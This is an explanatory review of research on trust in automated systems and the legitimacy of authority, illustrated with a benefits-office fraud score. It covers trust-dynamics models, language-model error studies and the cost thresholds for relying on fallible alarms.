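# Trust and Legitimacy: How They Affect Reliance on Automated Systems and Compliance with Authority

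## Trust, reliance, legitimacy and compliance defined

Engineers and psychologists who study automation use trust as their main explanation for why an operator follows a system or switches it off. Scholars of law and policing mainly use legitimacy to explain why people obey rules and help the officials who enforce them. Both questions arise when a government office uses an automated system.

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim and sees a fraud score of 82 out of 100, which a computer generated from the claimant's records. She can rely on the score and treat the claim as suspect, or she can read the file and make up her own mind. Say she relies on the score, and the office stops the payments and writes to the claimant asking for three months' money back. He then has to choose whether to accept the decision, and he may not know that a score played any part in it.

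Research on choices like the caseworker's started in cockpits and control rooms. Lee and See open their review, *Trust in automation* (2004), with accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Research on choices like the claimant's came out of courts and policing, where people can't opt out of the authority the way a pilot can usually switch off an autopilot. Bradford, Jackson and Hough, in *Trust in justice*, trace a long run of British work back to a 1983 study of policing in London, and they note that the polling company Gallup has asked Americans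 about their trust in the federal judiciary since 1972.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. So the caseworker's trust is what she thinks and feels about the score, and she relies on the score when she acts on it in handling the claim.

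Earlier writers had variously defined trust as an expectation, an intention and a kind of behaviour. If trust is the same thing as reliance, then "she relied on the score because she trusted it" is true by definition and explains nothing. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, following a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

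People also rely on things they do not trust. The caseworker may think the score is worthless and follow it anyway, because her manager counts how often staff override it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task affect how much people rely on an AI system, but not how much they trust it. That is roughly what one would expect if trust is a broad impression of the system and people decide case by case whether to rely on it.

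The main rival definition comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Willingness is closer to action than an attitude is, but Mayer and colleagues still distinguish being willing to take a risk from taking it. In the benefits office, the attitude is the belief that the score is usually right, the willingness is being prepared to decide this particular claim by it, and the reliance is stopping the payments.

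Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, reconcile the two definitions with the example of a car's navigation system. A driver may sincerely say that she trusts it to find the best route in rush hour and then stay on her usual road. On their account, she has weighed her opinion of the system against the perceived risk of doing without it, and only the result is trust in the sense of a willingness. They would prefer to call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness". A survey question such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures the attitude, so a researcher who uses the answer to predict what people will do overlooks this weighing. Both definitions are still in use. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for example, treats trust as accepting vulnerability and reliance as acting on advice. Lee and See's definition seems more useful for studying whether trust changes behaviour,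 because it leaves both the intention and the act to be explained.

Both definitions also assume that the person who trusts stands to lose something. This assumption fits a pilot much better than the caseworker. If the score is wrong, she may have an awkward conversation with her supervisor, while the claimant may be unable to pay his rent. Findings about people who are harmed by their own misplaced trust may not apply to officials whose misplaced trust mostly harms someone else.

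Trustworthiness means the qualities of a person, system or institution that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. Mayer and colleagues group these qualities under ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable). An accurate score that every caseworker ignores is trustworthy, at least in ability, even though nobody trusts it. Caseworkers may also trust a bad score because its display is slick.

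Researchers disagree about whether anyone can trust a score. Philosophers widely accept that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", as *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) puts it. For the philosopher Annette Baier, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. An alarm clock that fails to go off has not betrayed its owner. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to parties that people see as acting with a will of their own. Bradford and colleagues say that whoever receives trust must be an intentional actor, and they conclude that it makes little sense to talk about trusting the law. They compare the law to a heavy rock, which can crush a person but only if somebody moves it. Lee and See set no such condition, and their "agent" can be a piece of automation. Their usage works well enough for predicting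 what the caseworker does, because she has some attitude towards the score and researchers can measure it. The narrower usage better describes the claimant's complaint, because if the decision is wrong, the office has let him down and he has little reason to feel betrayed by a number.

### Legitimacy, compliance and cooperation

The claimant's choice raises the question of whether the office has any right to decide about him. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to an authority, that it has the right to decide and to be obeyed. An authority has normative legitimacy if it does have that right, whatever people believe.

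The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of legitimacy as a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he counted a regime as legitimate when its participants had a certain faith in it, which could come from tradition, the rulers' charisma or confidence in legality. He thought this faith produced more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit. Policing researchers also treat legitimacy as a matter of belief. Oliveira and Jackson, in *Legitimacy, trust and legal cynicism* (2021), describe perceived legitimacy as the belief that an institution uses its power in morally appropriate ways and the belief that it is entitled to expect people to comply. Someone who holds the second belief feels a duty to obey an instruction even when they disagree with it.

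Philosophers mostly ask the normative question. Many of them distinguish an authority that actually has the right to rule from one that is merely effective, meaning that it claims the right and enough people go along. Suppose the benefits office had no legal power to use the score and no claimant ever found out. A survey might still find high perceived legitimacy, but the office's right to make these decisions would be very doubtful. Legitimacy is also different from correctness. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust, and on a view like his, an office with every right to decide the claimant's case could still decide it wrongly.

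Some theorists think the distinction between belief and right is too sharp. David Beetham objected to Weber that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people under it, not just when they call it legitimate. Survey answers can therefore mislead. A claimant might tell an interviewer that the office has the right to decide, but also believe that nobody should lose their income without a human being reading the file. If the office stops payments without that review, its practice fails by his own standards, even though he said it had the right to decide.

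Compliance means following a rule or the direction of an authority. The claimant complies if he repays the money. (Research on alarms also uses "compliance" for responding when an alarm sounds, which is better called acting on an alarm.) Cooperation is help that goes beyond what the authority can compel, such as reporting a crime. The claimant would cooperate if he told the office about a gang that files claims under stolen names. Contestation means challenging a decision before someone able to change it. These can overlap. For example, a claimant can repay the money under protest and also appeal.

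Legitimacy relates to compliance much as trust relates to reliance, in that the first is an attitude and the second is behaviour. Eyal (2025) disagrees, arguing that what makes a law legitimate and how a state achieves compliance with it are the same question, but people often comply for reasons other than legitimacy. Oliveira and Jackson describe deterrence as a way institutions could, in principle, enforce the law without public support, as long as people think the risk of punishment outweighs the gain from breaking it, though they consider it costly and ineffective. A claimant who repays because he fears prosecution has complied, but his compliance is not evidence that he thinks the office was entitled to ask.

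### How trust and legitimacy differ

Hawdon (2008), in *Legitimacy, Trust, Social Capital, and Policing Styles*, complained that much policing research conflated trust and legitimacy, which are related but distinct. Part of the reason is the influence of the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose theory ties legitimacy to fair treatment. Jackson and Gau (2015), in *Carving up concepts*, point out that Tyler's definition of legitimacy, the most influential one, includes trust in the institution. They instead define trust as a positive expectation that officials will behave in ways people value, and legitimacy as the belief that an institution has properties that justify its power, together with the duty to obey that follows from this belief.

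Trust and legitimacy can exist without each other. The claimant may fully trust a charity's benefits adviser, whose calculations have always been right, but the adviser has no right to cut his payments. He may also think the benefits office is careless and rude but still accept that an elected parliament gave it the job of deciding claims. Oliveira and Jackson note a related pattern in policing, where some people approve of the content of the law but are hostile to those who enforce it. Levi (2019) argues in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* that beliefs that a government is untrustworthy raise doubts about its legitimacy when people also believe that the government or its policies came about undemocratically.

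According to Jackson and Gau, trust and legitimacy overlap in practice when people judge whether the police are a proper institution by whether officers use their power properly. Whether people do this has to be tested, and a definition that assumes the answer makes it harder to test. If a questionnaire counts "I trust the police" towards a person's legitimacy score, measured trust and legitimacy will rise and fall together regardless of how the two are related in people's minds.

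Bradford and colleagues point out that the police provide a service people can choose to use, as when they report a burglary, and also impose controls people have to submit to, such as a search. Officers need a person's trust for the report but not necessarily for the search, although trust makes the search go more smoothly. A benefits office likewise needs people to come forward and apply, and can also investigate them against their will.

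### Three meanings of "precondition"

People who call trust or legitimacy a precondition may have quite different claims in mind.

A necessary condition is one without which the outcome does not happen. The caseworker cannot rely on a score she has not seen or been told about, so knowing the score is necessary for relying on it. Knowing it is not enough, because she may still ignore it.

A sufficient condition guarantees the outcome on its own. If the software blocks every claim that scores above 80 and staff cannot undo the block, that setting is sufficient for the office to act on a score of 82, whatever the caseworker thinks of it. The setting is not necessary, since many caseworkers would have acted on the score without it.

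A contributing cause makes an outcome more likely and acts alongside other causes. For example, a caseworker with forty files to finish by evening is probably more inclined to accept the score without checking it than one with four. Workload alone doesn't determine whether a caseworker checks.

All three readings need to be tested against the evidence on automation and policing, because different findings count against each. One clear case of reliance without trust refutes the claim that trust is necessary for reliance, and one clear case of trust without reliance refutes the claim that it is sufficient. Neither case refutes the claim that trust contributes to reliance. To test that claim, researchers need to check whether people who trust a system more also rely on it more when the task and workload are the same, and preferably whether raising or lowering trust changes what they do. The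 same reasoning applies to legitimacy and compliance.

Cases involving individuals already count against the strict readings. The caseworker who follows a score she despises relies on it without trusting it, while Lee and See's operator trusts the automation but has no time to engage it. Mayer and colleagues say that trust is not necessary for cooperation in their broader, everyday sense of working together. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. No definition can establish how common such cases are.

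The claim that trust is necessary is harder to dismiss when it concerns whole institutions rather than individuals. Bradford and colleagues write that, as an empirical matter, the legal systems of democratic countries cannot function without citizens' trust, since police and courts need informants, witnesses and jurors. Later in the chapter they make the weaker claim that low trust at the very least makes the work of criminal justice agencies much harder, which makes trust a contributing cause. The stronger claim could be true even though individuals cooperate without trust every day, because a court can manage with one juror who distrusts it but perhaps not with a whole city of them. Testing it would require comparing whole police forces or benefits offices, or studying the same one over many years. A survey of individuals would not be enough.

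## How trust in an automated system forms and changes

If trust helps explain why the caseworker relies on a fraud score, it matters where her trust came from and whether it would change if the score got better or worse. Lee and See describe a loop in which trust affects how people use a system, and using it gives them new reasons to trust or distrust it.

### The loop from information to reliance

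The loop starts with information about the score, which the caseworker gets by seeing some of its results, reading the guidance and hearing what colleagues think of it. From this she forms beliefs, for instance that the score does badly with claimants who have several employers, and her trust is based on these beliefs. Her trust then combines with her workload, the risk she sees, the effort of using the score and her confidence in her own judgement to determine whether she intends to use it. If she relies on the score, she sees how it performs, and that new information feeds back into her beliefs.

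Small differences in initial trust can grow through this loop. Lee and See describe how two operators with almost the same initial attitude might diverge. The one slightly more inclined to trust the automation switches it on, watches it work and trusts it more. The other stays with manual control, and his trust may decline. The loop can also preserve unearned trust, since people check a highly trusted system less often and so miss some of its faults.

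Someone who has stopped using a system may never find out that it has improved. For example, a caseworker might switch off a tool that automatically sorts claims because it sent several honest claimants for investigation. If the supplier then fixes the tool, nothing in her daily work will show her the improvement, because she no longer sees how it sorts claims. If the tool instead showed a score beside every claim, she could ignore the scores and still notice, as investigations finished, that they had been right lately.

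Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, put this difference into equations. When an operator can observe the automation, the operator's belief about its capability, B, moves towards its true capability, C:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

Here n counts steps in time, and b₁ is larger the worse the display is at conveying what the automation is doing. If b₁ is 1, the belief catches up in a single step. If b₁ is 10, it closes a tenth of the gap each time. When the operator cannot observe the automation, the belief drifts back towards whatever the operator thought at the start:

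B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀) × [B(0) − B(n−1)]

A larger b₀ slows this drift. C does not appear in this equation, so repairing the automation does not change the operator's belief.

Gao and Lee then simulated operators who faced the same faults with both types of automation. Reliance was the same for both until the automation recovered. After that, operators who could watch it without using it were more likely to go back to it. This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it cannot prove that real people keep avoiding automation that has recovered for this reason. But it could explain why some experiments conflict. In one, trust in an automatic pump never fully recovered after the pump became reliable again, while in others people went back to the automation immediately.

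### What people know and how they judge it

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. For example, the caseworker may know that 40 of the last 50 claims scoring above 80 were fraudulent. Process is how the system works, for example by comparing declared earnings with tax records. Purpose is why the system was built and whether people are using it as the designers intended. She might learn that the designers meant the score to decide which files staff read first, but that the office now uses it to stop payments.

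Lee and See base trust in automation on its performance, process and purpose, which correspond to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues identify as grounds for trusting a person. Purpose is harder to apply to automation, because a system such as a fraud score has no intentions towards anybody. But Lee and See argue that automation embodies its designers' intentions, and that people tend to attribute motives to machines that speak or otherwise seem human.

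People also infer one kind of information from another. For example, they may take a good record as a sign of a sound method. Trust suffers if these inferences clash with what they see, and it is more fragile when it rests on only one kind of information. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose had a good deal of faith in it from the beginning. Researchers had once expected trust in a machine to grow in a fixed order, with people finding it predictable before they had faith in it. A new caseworker is in a similar position to those operators on her first morning, when she has a memo about the score but no experience of it.

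People can process information about an automated system in ways that Lee and See call analytic, analogical and affective. A caseworker who judges an automated score analytically compares its record with her own and considers the consequences of a wrong decision. She judges it analogically if she goes by its category or reputation, perhaps because the same supplier made a payroll system that has never failed. Even gossip can influence how people respond to a system. In one study that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect.

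The affective process is the influence of feelings on trust. A plant worker whose boiler had been computerised told the researcher Shoshana Zuboff that he used to judge it by its sound and the colour of the fire. "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells," he said. Lee and See think feeling influences reasoning about trust more than reasoning influences feeling. They cite studies of patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, who could still reason well but made poor choices in a gambling task. Healthy participants started avoiding the risky options before they could say which ones were risky. These studies are good evidence that emotion matters in decisions under risk, but they did not test trust in machines.

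### The pasteurisation experiments

In 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray published the best-known measurements of how trust changes over time. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the 1992 experiment. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after each fault.

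In his dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) reports that both transient and continuous faults affected trust over several trials rather than all at once. After a transient fault, trust fell and then gradually recovered. When the fault was continuous, trust kept falling until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it.

Lee and Moray described this pattern with a time-series equation, which *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives in this form:

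Trust(t) = φ₁Trust(t−1) + A₁Performance(t) + A₁φ₂Performance(t−1) + A₂Fault(t) + A₂φ₃Fault(t−1) + a(t)

Trust on trial t depends on trust on the previous trial, on how well the plant ran on both trials, and on whether there was a fault on either. The A terms weight performance and faults, the φ terms determine how much the previous trial still counts, and a(t) is random variation. According to Gao and Lee, a value of 0.5 for the inertia of trust fitted the 1992 data well. At that value, if a fault lowers trust by four points, trust will still be two points lower on the next trial and one point lower on the trial after that, ignoring the other terms.

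An equation of this kind implies that trust returns to its old level if performance recovers and the faults stop. Trust in the pump did not fully recover, so something else must have affected it. Lee and See suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic pump was working.

The experiments also showed that distrust can be quite specific. A fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process control simulation*, found that distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component but not to a separate component. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even when it had no effect on the whole system's performance. Predictability also mattered, since a small fault with erratic results lowered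 trust more than a large but constant error. A caseworker could probably work with a score that always runs ten points too high for self-employed people, because she can subtract ten, but she can't correct one that is off by a few points at random.

Lee and Moray introduced very few faults, so Yang and colleagues tested what happens when a system fails often. Their 75 participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with help from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and rated their trust in it after each of 40 trials. Failures again changed trust more than successes did, but the size of the change also depended on the participant's own performance. Trust fell more after a failure if the participant's final answer was wrong, and rose more after a correct recommendation if the participant had got the answer wrong on their own. Two people could therefore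 receive the same recommendations from the same aid but trust it to different degrees.

### Trust relative to self-confidence

In their later work Lee and Moray asked operators to rate their confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the automation. Operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust was higher than their self-confidence, and manual control when it was lower. Previous use and individual bias also played a part. In simplified form:

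Use(t) = φUse(t−1) + A[Trust(t) − Self-confidence(t)] + bias + a(t)

Lee reports that a time-series model of trust and self-confidence, with individual biases included, explained 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults replicated the result. These high figures reflect more than trust, since an operator who left the pump on automatic in the last trial will often do so again out of habit, and some operators like automation more than others.

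Operators seldom used the automation for only part of a trial. Gao and Lee reproduced this all-or-nothing pattern in their simulation, where the chance of using automatic control, as a percentage, followed the curve

y = 100 / (1 + e^(−5.13(x + 0.09)))

with x standing for trust minus self-confidence. When the two are equal, the chance is about 61 per cent, which reflects a slight bias towards automation. If trust is half a unit higher it rises to about 95 per cent, and if trust is half a unit lower it falls to about 11 per cent.

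Reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own ability, which is a good reason not to predict it from trust alone. Two caseworkers may both rate an automated fraud score six out of ten, but the one who rates her own ability to spot fraud at four will probably use it, while the one who rates hers at eight probably won't. This fits a study of a car navigation aid, cited by Lee and See, in which errors reduced trust and reliance more when drivers knew the city than when they didn't. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Someone may therefore under-rely on a good system even when they judge the system itself quite accurately.

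### Which factors matter most

Self-confidence is one of many influences on trust. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also called *Trust in Automation*, examined 101 papers containing 127 studies, published between 2002 and 2013, and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including workload, risk and the person's confidence in doing the task. Learned trust comes from the person's knowledge and experience of the particular system. The faults in the pasteurisation plant changed learned trust. The operators' individual biases look more like dispositional trust, since Lee found that they corresponded to general attitudes towards automation.

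A trusting disposition does not necessarily make someone careless. Lee and See mention an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low caught 18.7 per cent. People also differ in how their trust changes. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) mentions earlier research that sorted people into rational decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. An average across all three groups might describe very few people accurately.

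*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) combined experimental results to measure how strong these influences are. It used 164 pairwise effect sizes, which compare trust between conditions, from 30 studies, and 63 correlations from 16 studies. The average effect across all factors was 0.48 of a standard deviation, which is usually called medium. Characteristics of the person and of the automation had similar effects in the pairwise comparisons, at 0.49 and 0.53. The correlations differed much more, at 0.16 for the person and 0.41 for the automation. When squared, they suggest that characteristics of the person account for about 3 per cent of the variation in trust and characteristics of the automation for about 17 per cent.

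The system itself probably matters more to trust than who is using it, though the evidence for this comes mainly from correlations. Schaefer and colleagues found too few studies to estimate the effect of the environment. This is a serious gap for understanding the benefits office, where targets and deadlines may matter a great deal. There is much more research on trust between people. In *How and why humans trust*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023) drew on 338 studies. In the experimental ones, a person's reputation and the closeness between the two people best predicted how trustworthy that person seemed. A fraud score can also have a reputation, but it is hard to see how closeness could apply to it.

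### Trust in systems that respond to people

Lee and Moray's operators supervised pumps and a heater, with a clear idea of what each was supposed to do. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee argue that research based on such supervision misses much of what matters with more capable AI because it treats trust as a problem of giving the operator the right information at the right time. They agree that information matters, but say that people doing complex work must decide despite gaps in their knowledge that no display can fill. Too much information can also wear people out and tempt them to let the machine decide.

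In their view, long-term trust also depends on responsivity, a system's ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. They propose five working criteria for it. In the benefits office, a responsive system would tell the caseworker when it lacked the records to score a claim (ability), detect if she had missed a warning (human-centredness), make clear which tasks were hers (collaboration), and take account of changes in the claimant's circumstances (contextualisation). It would also put shared goals ahead of her own when they conflicted (prioritisation). If she wanted to clear forty files by evening and the office wanted correct decisions, the system would slow her down, and she might well trust it less as a result.

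The argument is plausible, but so far it has little direct evidence. Chiou and Lee say they know of no existing instrument for measuring responsivity in human–machine systems. Their team drew up 15 items from its own expertise, grouped them under the five criteria, and searched the literature for studies that supported or contradicted them. The team found substantial support, which suggests that the list is sensible. To show that responsivity affects trust separately from reliability, researchers would have to compare equally accurate systems that respond to people differently.

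### Losing and repairing trust in language models

Operators in the pasteurisation plant could see when a pump was failing, but people who ask a language model for advice often can't tell whether the answer was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant before answering again. The questions were hard enough that an earlier group got only 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing. Depending on the condition, the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never.

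In a study by Jones and colleagues, when participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate assistant 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the accurate one 38 per cent. Jones and colleagues call this trust, but they measured reliance, meaning whether people adopted the assistant's answer. Reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

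People learn little about a system from using it unless they also find out whether it was right. A caseworker who stops payments because of a score may never learn that the claimant was honest, particularly if the claimant doesn't appeal. The experiment probably somewhat overstates the problem for familiar subjects, because Jones and colleagues chose questions that people could not easily judge for themselves.

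Not everyone who knows that a language model makes things up loses trust in it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people react to fluent but false answers, 49 per cent of participants said their trust had not changed, 20 per cent reported a minor decrease and 31 per cent a significant loss. Some of the last group had apparently never heard of such errors until they saw one in the survey. Many participants said their trust depended on what was at stake. One would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, especially in areas they knew nothing about. Lee and Moray's operators, by contrast, leaned towards automation when they doubted themselves. This may be because an operator can see whether the plant is running properly without being good at running it, whereas spotting a false answer takes some knowledge.

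Research on robots suggests that words alone do not repair trust very well. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review with mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations, and reports that such strategies did not fully restore trust. For chatbots, *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that users generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but disagreed about what kind of apology suited a made-up answer. The study compared apologies only with one another, so users might have been just as happy with a plain correction.

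In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested whether it matters who corrects a chatbot's mistake. A chatbot named Drew made small talk with 120 people and then told them something false, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the mistake. All three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs. However, on a seven-point scale, people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did.

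This is close to the comparison needed for Chiou and Lee's argument, because Drew made the same kind of error in every group and only the response to it differed. Self-correction left Drew with more credibility than an outside correction did. Sen and Lee go further and conclude that self-correction did not damage Drew's credibility, but their comparison does not support that, because they had no group in which Drew made no mistake and they compared the groups on ratings from the end of the experiment. The higher rating also did not mean that Drew had become more accurate.

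Improving a system may restore trust better than any apology. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which updates that showed real improvement raised trust above its original level, while no purely verbal strategy fully restored it after repeated failures. But people have to see the improvement, and those who lost the most trust may already have stopped using the system.

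## When relying on a fallible system is the right decision

Winning back the caseworker's trust would only help if she should be relying on the system. Whether she should depends on how likely the system is to be right in the case at hand and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A system that makes many mistakes can therefore still be worth following, and even a fairly accurate one may not justify a drastic step.

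### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Take a simpler tool than the fraud score, one that either flags a claim as suspect or stays silent. If the caseworker acts on a flag and the claim is honest, she causes a needless cost, C. If she does nothing and the claim is fraudulent, the result is the cost of a missed event, M. (M is the extra loss from missing a fraud instead of acting on it.) Write p for the probability of fraud given the flag. Then:

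Expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C

Expected cost of doing nothing = p × M

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)C is less than pM, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for acting on a warning is a 50 per cent chance that it is true. The threshold falls as a miss becomes worse compared with a false alarm, so it can be right to act on a warning that is probably false. For example, it makes sense to leave a building when the fire alarm rings, even if the last five alarms were false.

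Suppose that 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, and that the tool flags 95 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 10 per cent of the honest ones. In 10,000 claims, the expected numbers are:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

About 16 per cent of the claims the system flags are fraudulent (190 out of 1,170), and about 99.9 per cent of the claims it doesn't flag are honest (8,820 out of 8,830). Most flags are false because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so flagging a tenth of the honest claims produces far more flags than catching nearly all of the fraudulent ones.

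Suppose a caseworker must decide whether to read a flagged claimant's file, and missing a fraud costs 20 times as much as reading an honest claimant's file, which costs C. Reading the file is worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. Flagged claims exceed this threshold, so she should read every flagged file. Over the 10,000 claims, she wastes 980C on honest claimants, whereas ignoring the flags would cost 190 × 20C, or 3,800C, in missed frauds.

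Stopping the payments would do an honest claimant much more harm, so suppose that missing a fraud is only four times as bad as wrongly stopping payments. The threshold rises to 20 per cent, and she should not stop anyone's payments because of a flag alone. Doing so would cause 980C of harm, compared with 760C for leaving the payments running.

If the caseworker correctly believes that about one flag in six is right, she should follow a flag when deciding whether to read a file but not when deciding whether to stop payments. Calibrated trust is therefore not enough for appropriate reliance, because she also has to know how harmful mistakes would be in each decision.

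People often get p badly wrong. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, describe the standard medical example. Of the women screened, 1 per cent have breast cancer, and the test detects 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. Only about 7 per cent of the women who test positive have cancer, yet physicians often give the detection rate of 80 per cent instead. A caseworker who hears that the tool "catches 95 per cent of fraud" could likewise conclude that a flagged claimant is almost certainly guilty. Giving her counts, such as 190 out of 1,170, may help, though von Felten and colleagues point out that these still require some mental arithmetic.

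Biased training data can make the problem worse. In an online experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from an AI system. When the system had learned from data with too many dengue cases, participants were worse at adjusting their reliance to the quality of the advice. The system's bias and the participants' failure to account for dengue's rarity reinforced each other. The study was small, but the same could plausibly happen in a benefits office if the supplier trained its tool mostly on proven frauds.

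### What the person can add

So far the caseworker has had only the flag to go on. Her own evidence also changes p, and the change is easiest to calculate with odds. Before the flag, the odds of fraud are 2 to 98. The tool flags fraudulent claims 9.5 times as often as honest ones, so a flag raises the odds to 19 to 98. Suppose she then reads the file and finds a discrepancy that is twice as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones. The odds double to 38 to 98, a probability of about 28 per cent. That is above the 20 per cent threshold, so stopping the payments is now the better decision. Doubling the odds is correct only if the discrepancy is new information. If the tool flagged the claim because of it, she would be counting it twice.

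Sometimes a person's own evidence should not affect whether they follow a system. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives the example of a control-room alert that indicates when a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is so much more accurate than the operator that, given the costs, the best strategy is to start cleaning whenever it sounds, even if the operator suspects it is wrong. The paper puts the operator's share of responsibility at zero, because someone who always follows the alert contributes nothing to the choice of action. Total reliance can therefore be appropriate, though it leaves the operator's purpose unclear.

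Checking also takes effort, which the threshold rule leaves out. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI system's recommendation or work out the answer alone. The person accepts when the system's chance of being right is higher than their own chance minus an amount that reflects the effort of solving the problem. A caseworker who would be right 80 per cent of the time may follow a tool that is right 75 per cent of the time, because five more correct decisions in a hundred are not worth the work to her. They may well be worth it to the claimants, so her reliance on the tool can be sensible by her own standards but excessive by theirs.

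Advice can lead even a perfectly rational person to worse decisions by changing how much they investigate. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies someone who receives advice, chooses how much further information to pay for, and then acts. It measures the quality of the decision by the payoff of the final action, excluding the cost of the information. Advice never lowers the average quality of the decision when there are only two possibilities, such as fraud and no fraud, but it can when there are three or more.

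In one example, treatment could help a patient a little (a payoff of 1), help a lot (3) or cause harm (−3). Without advice, the doctor orders tests before deciding whether to treat. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip the tests, and the loss from skipping them can exceed the gain from the advice. The same could happen with benefit claims, which may be honest, fraudulent or mistaken.

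Chen and colleagues also give a general condition under which advice never lowers the expected payoff. Let G be the expected payoff of the final action for each belief the person might hold before investigating. Advice moves the person from a starting belief to one of several possible beliefs, which average out to the starting one. If G is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, the average payoff with advice is at least as high as without it. If G is not convex, some advice lowers the average payoff for some starting belief. All of this assumes that the person interprets the advice correctly, so these losses are in addition to any caused by misinterpreting it.

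### Acting on an alarm and staying passive while it is silent

People who use an alarm have to decide what to do when it sounds and what to do while it is silent. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called acting on an alarm "compliance" and staying passive during silence "reliance". Both count as reliance in the ordinary sense. The caseworker complies when she opens a flagged file, and she relies, in Meyer's sense, when she pays an unflagged claim without looking into it.

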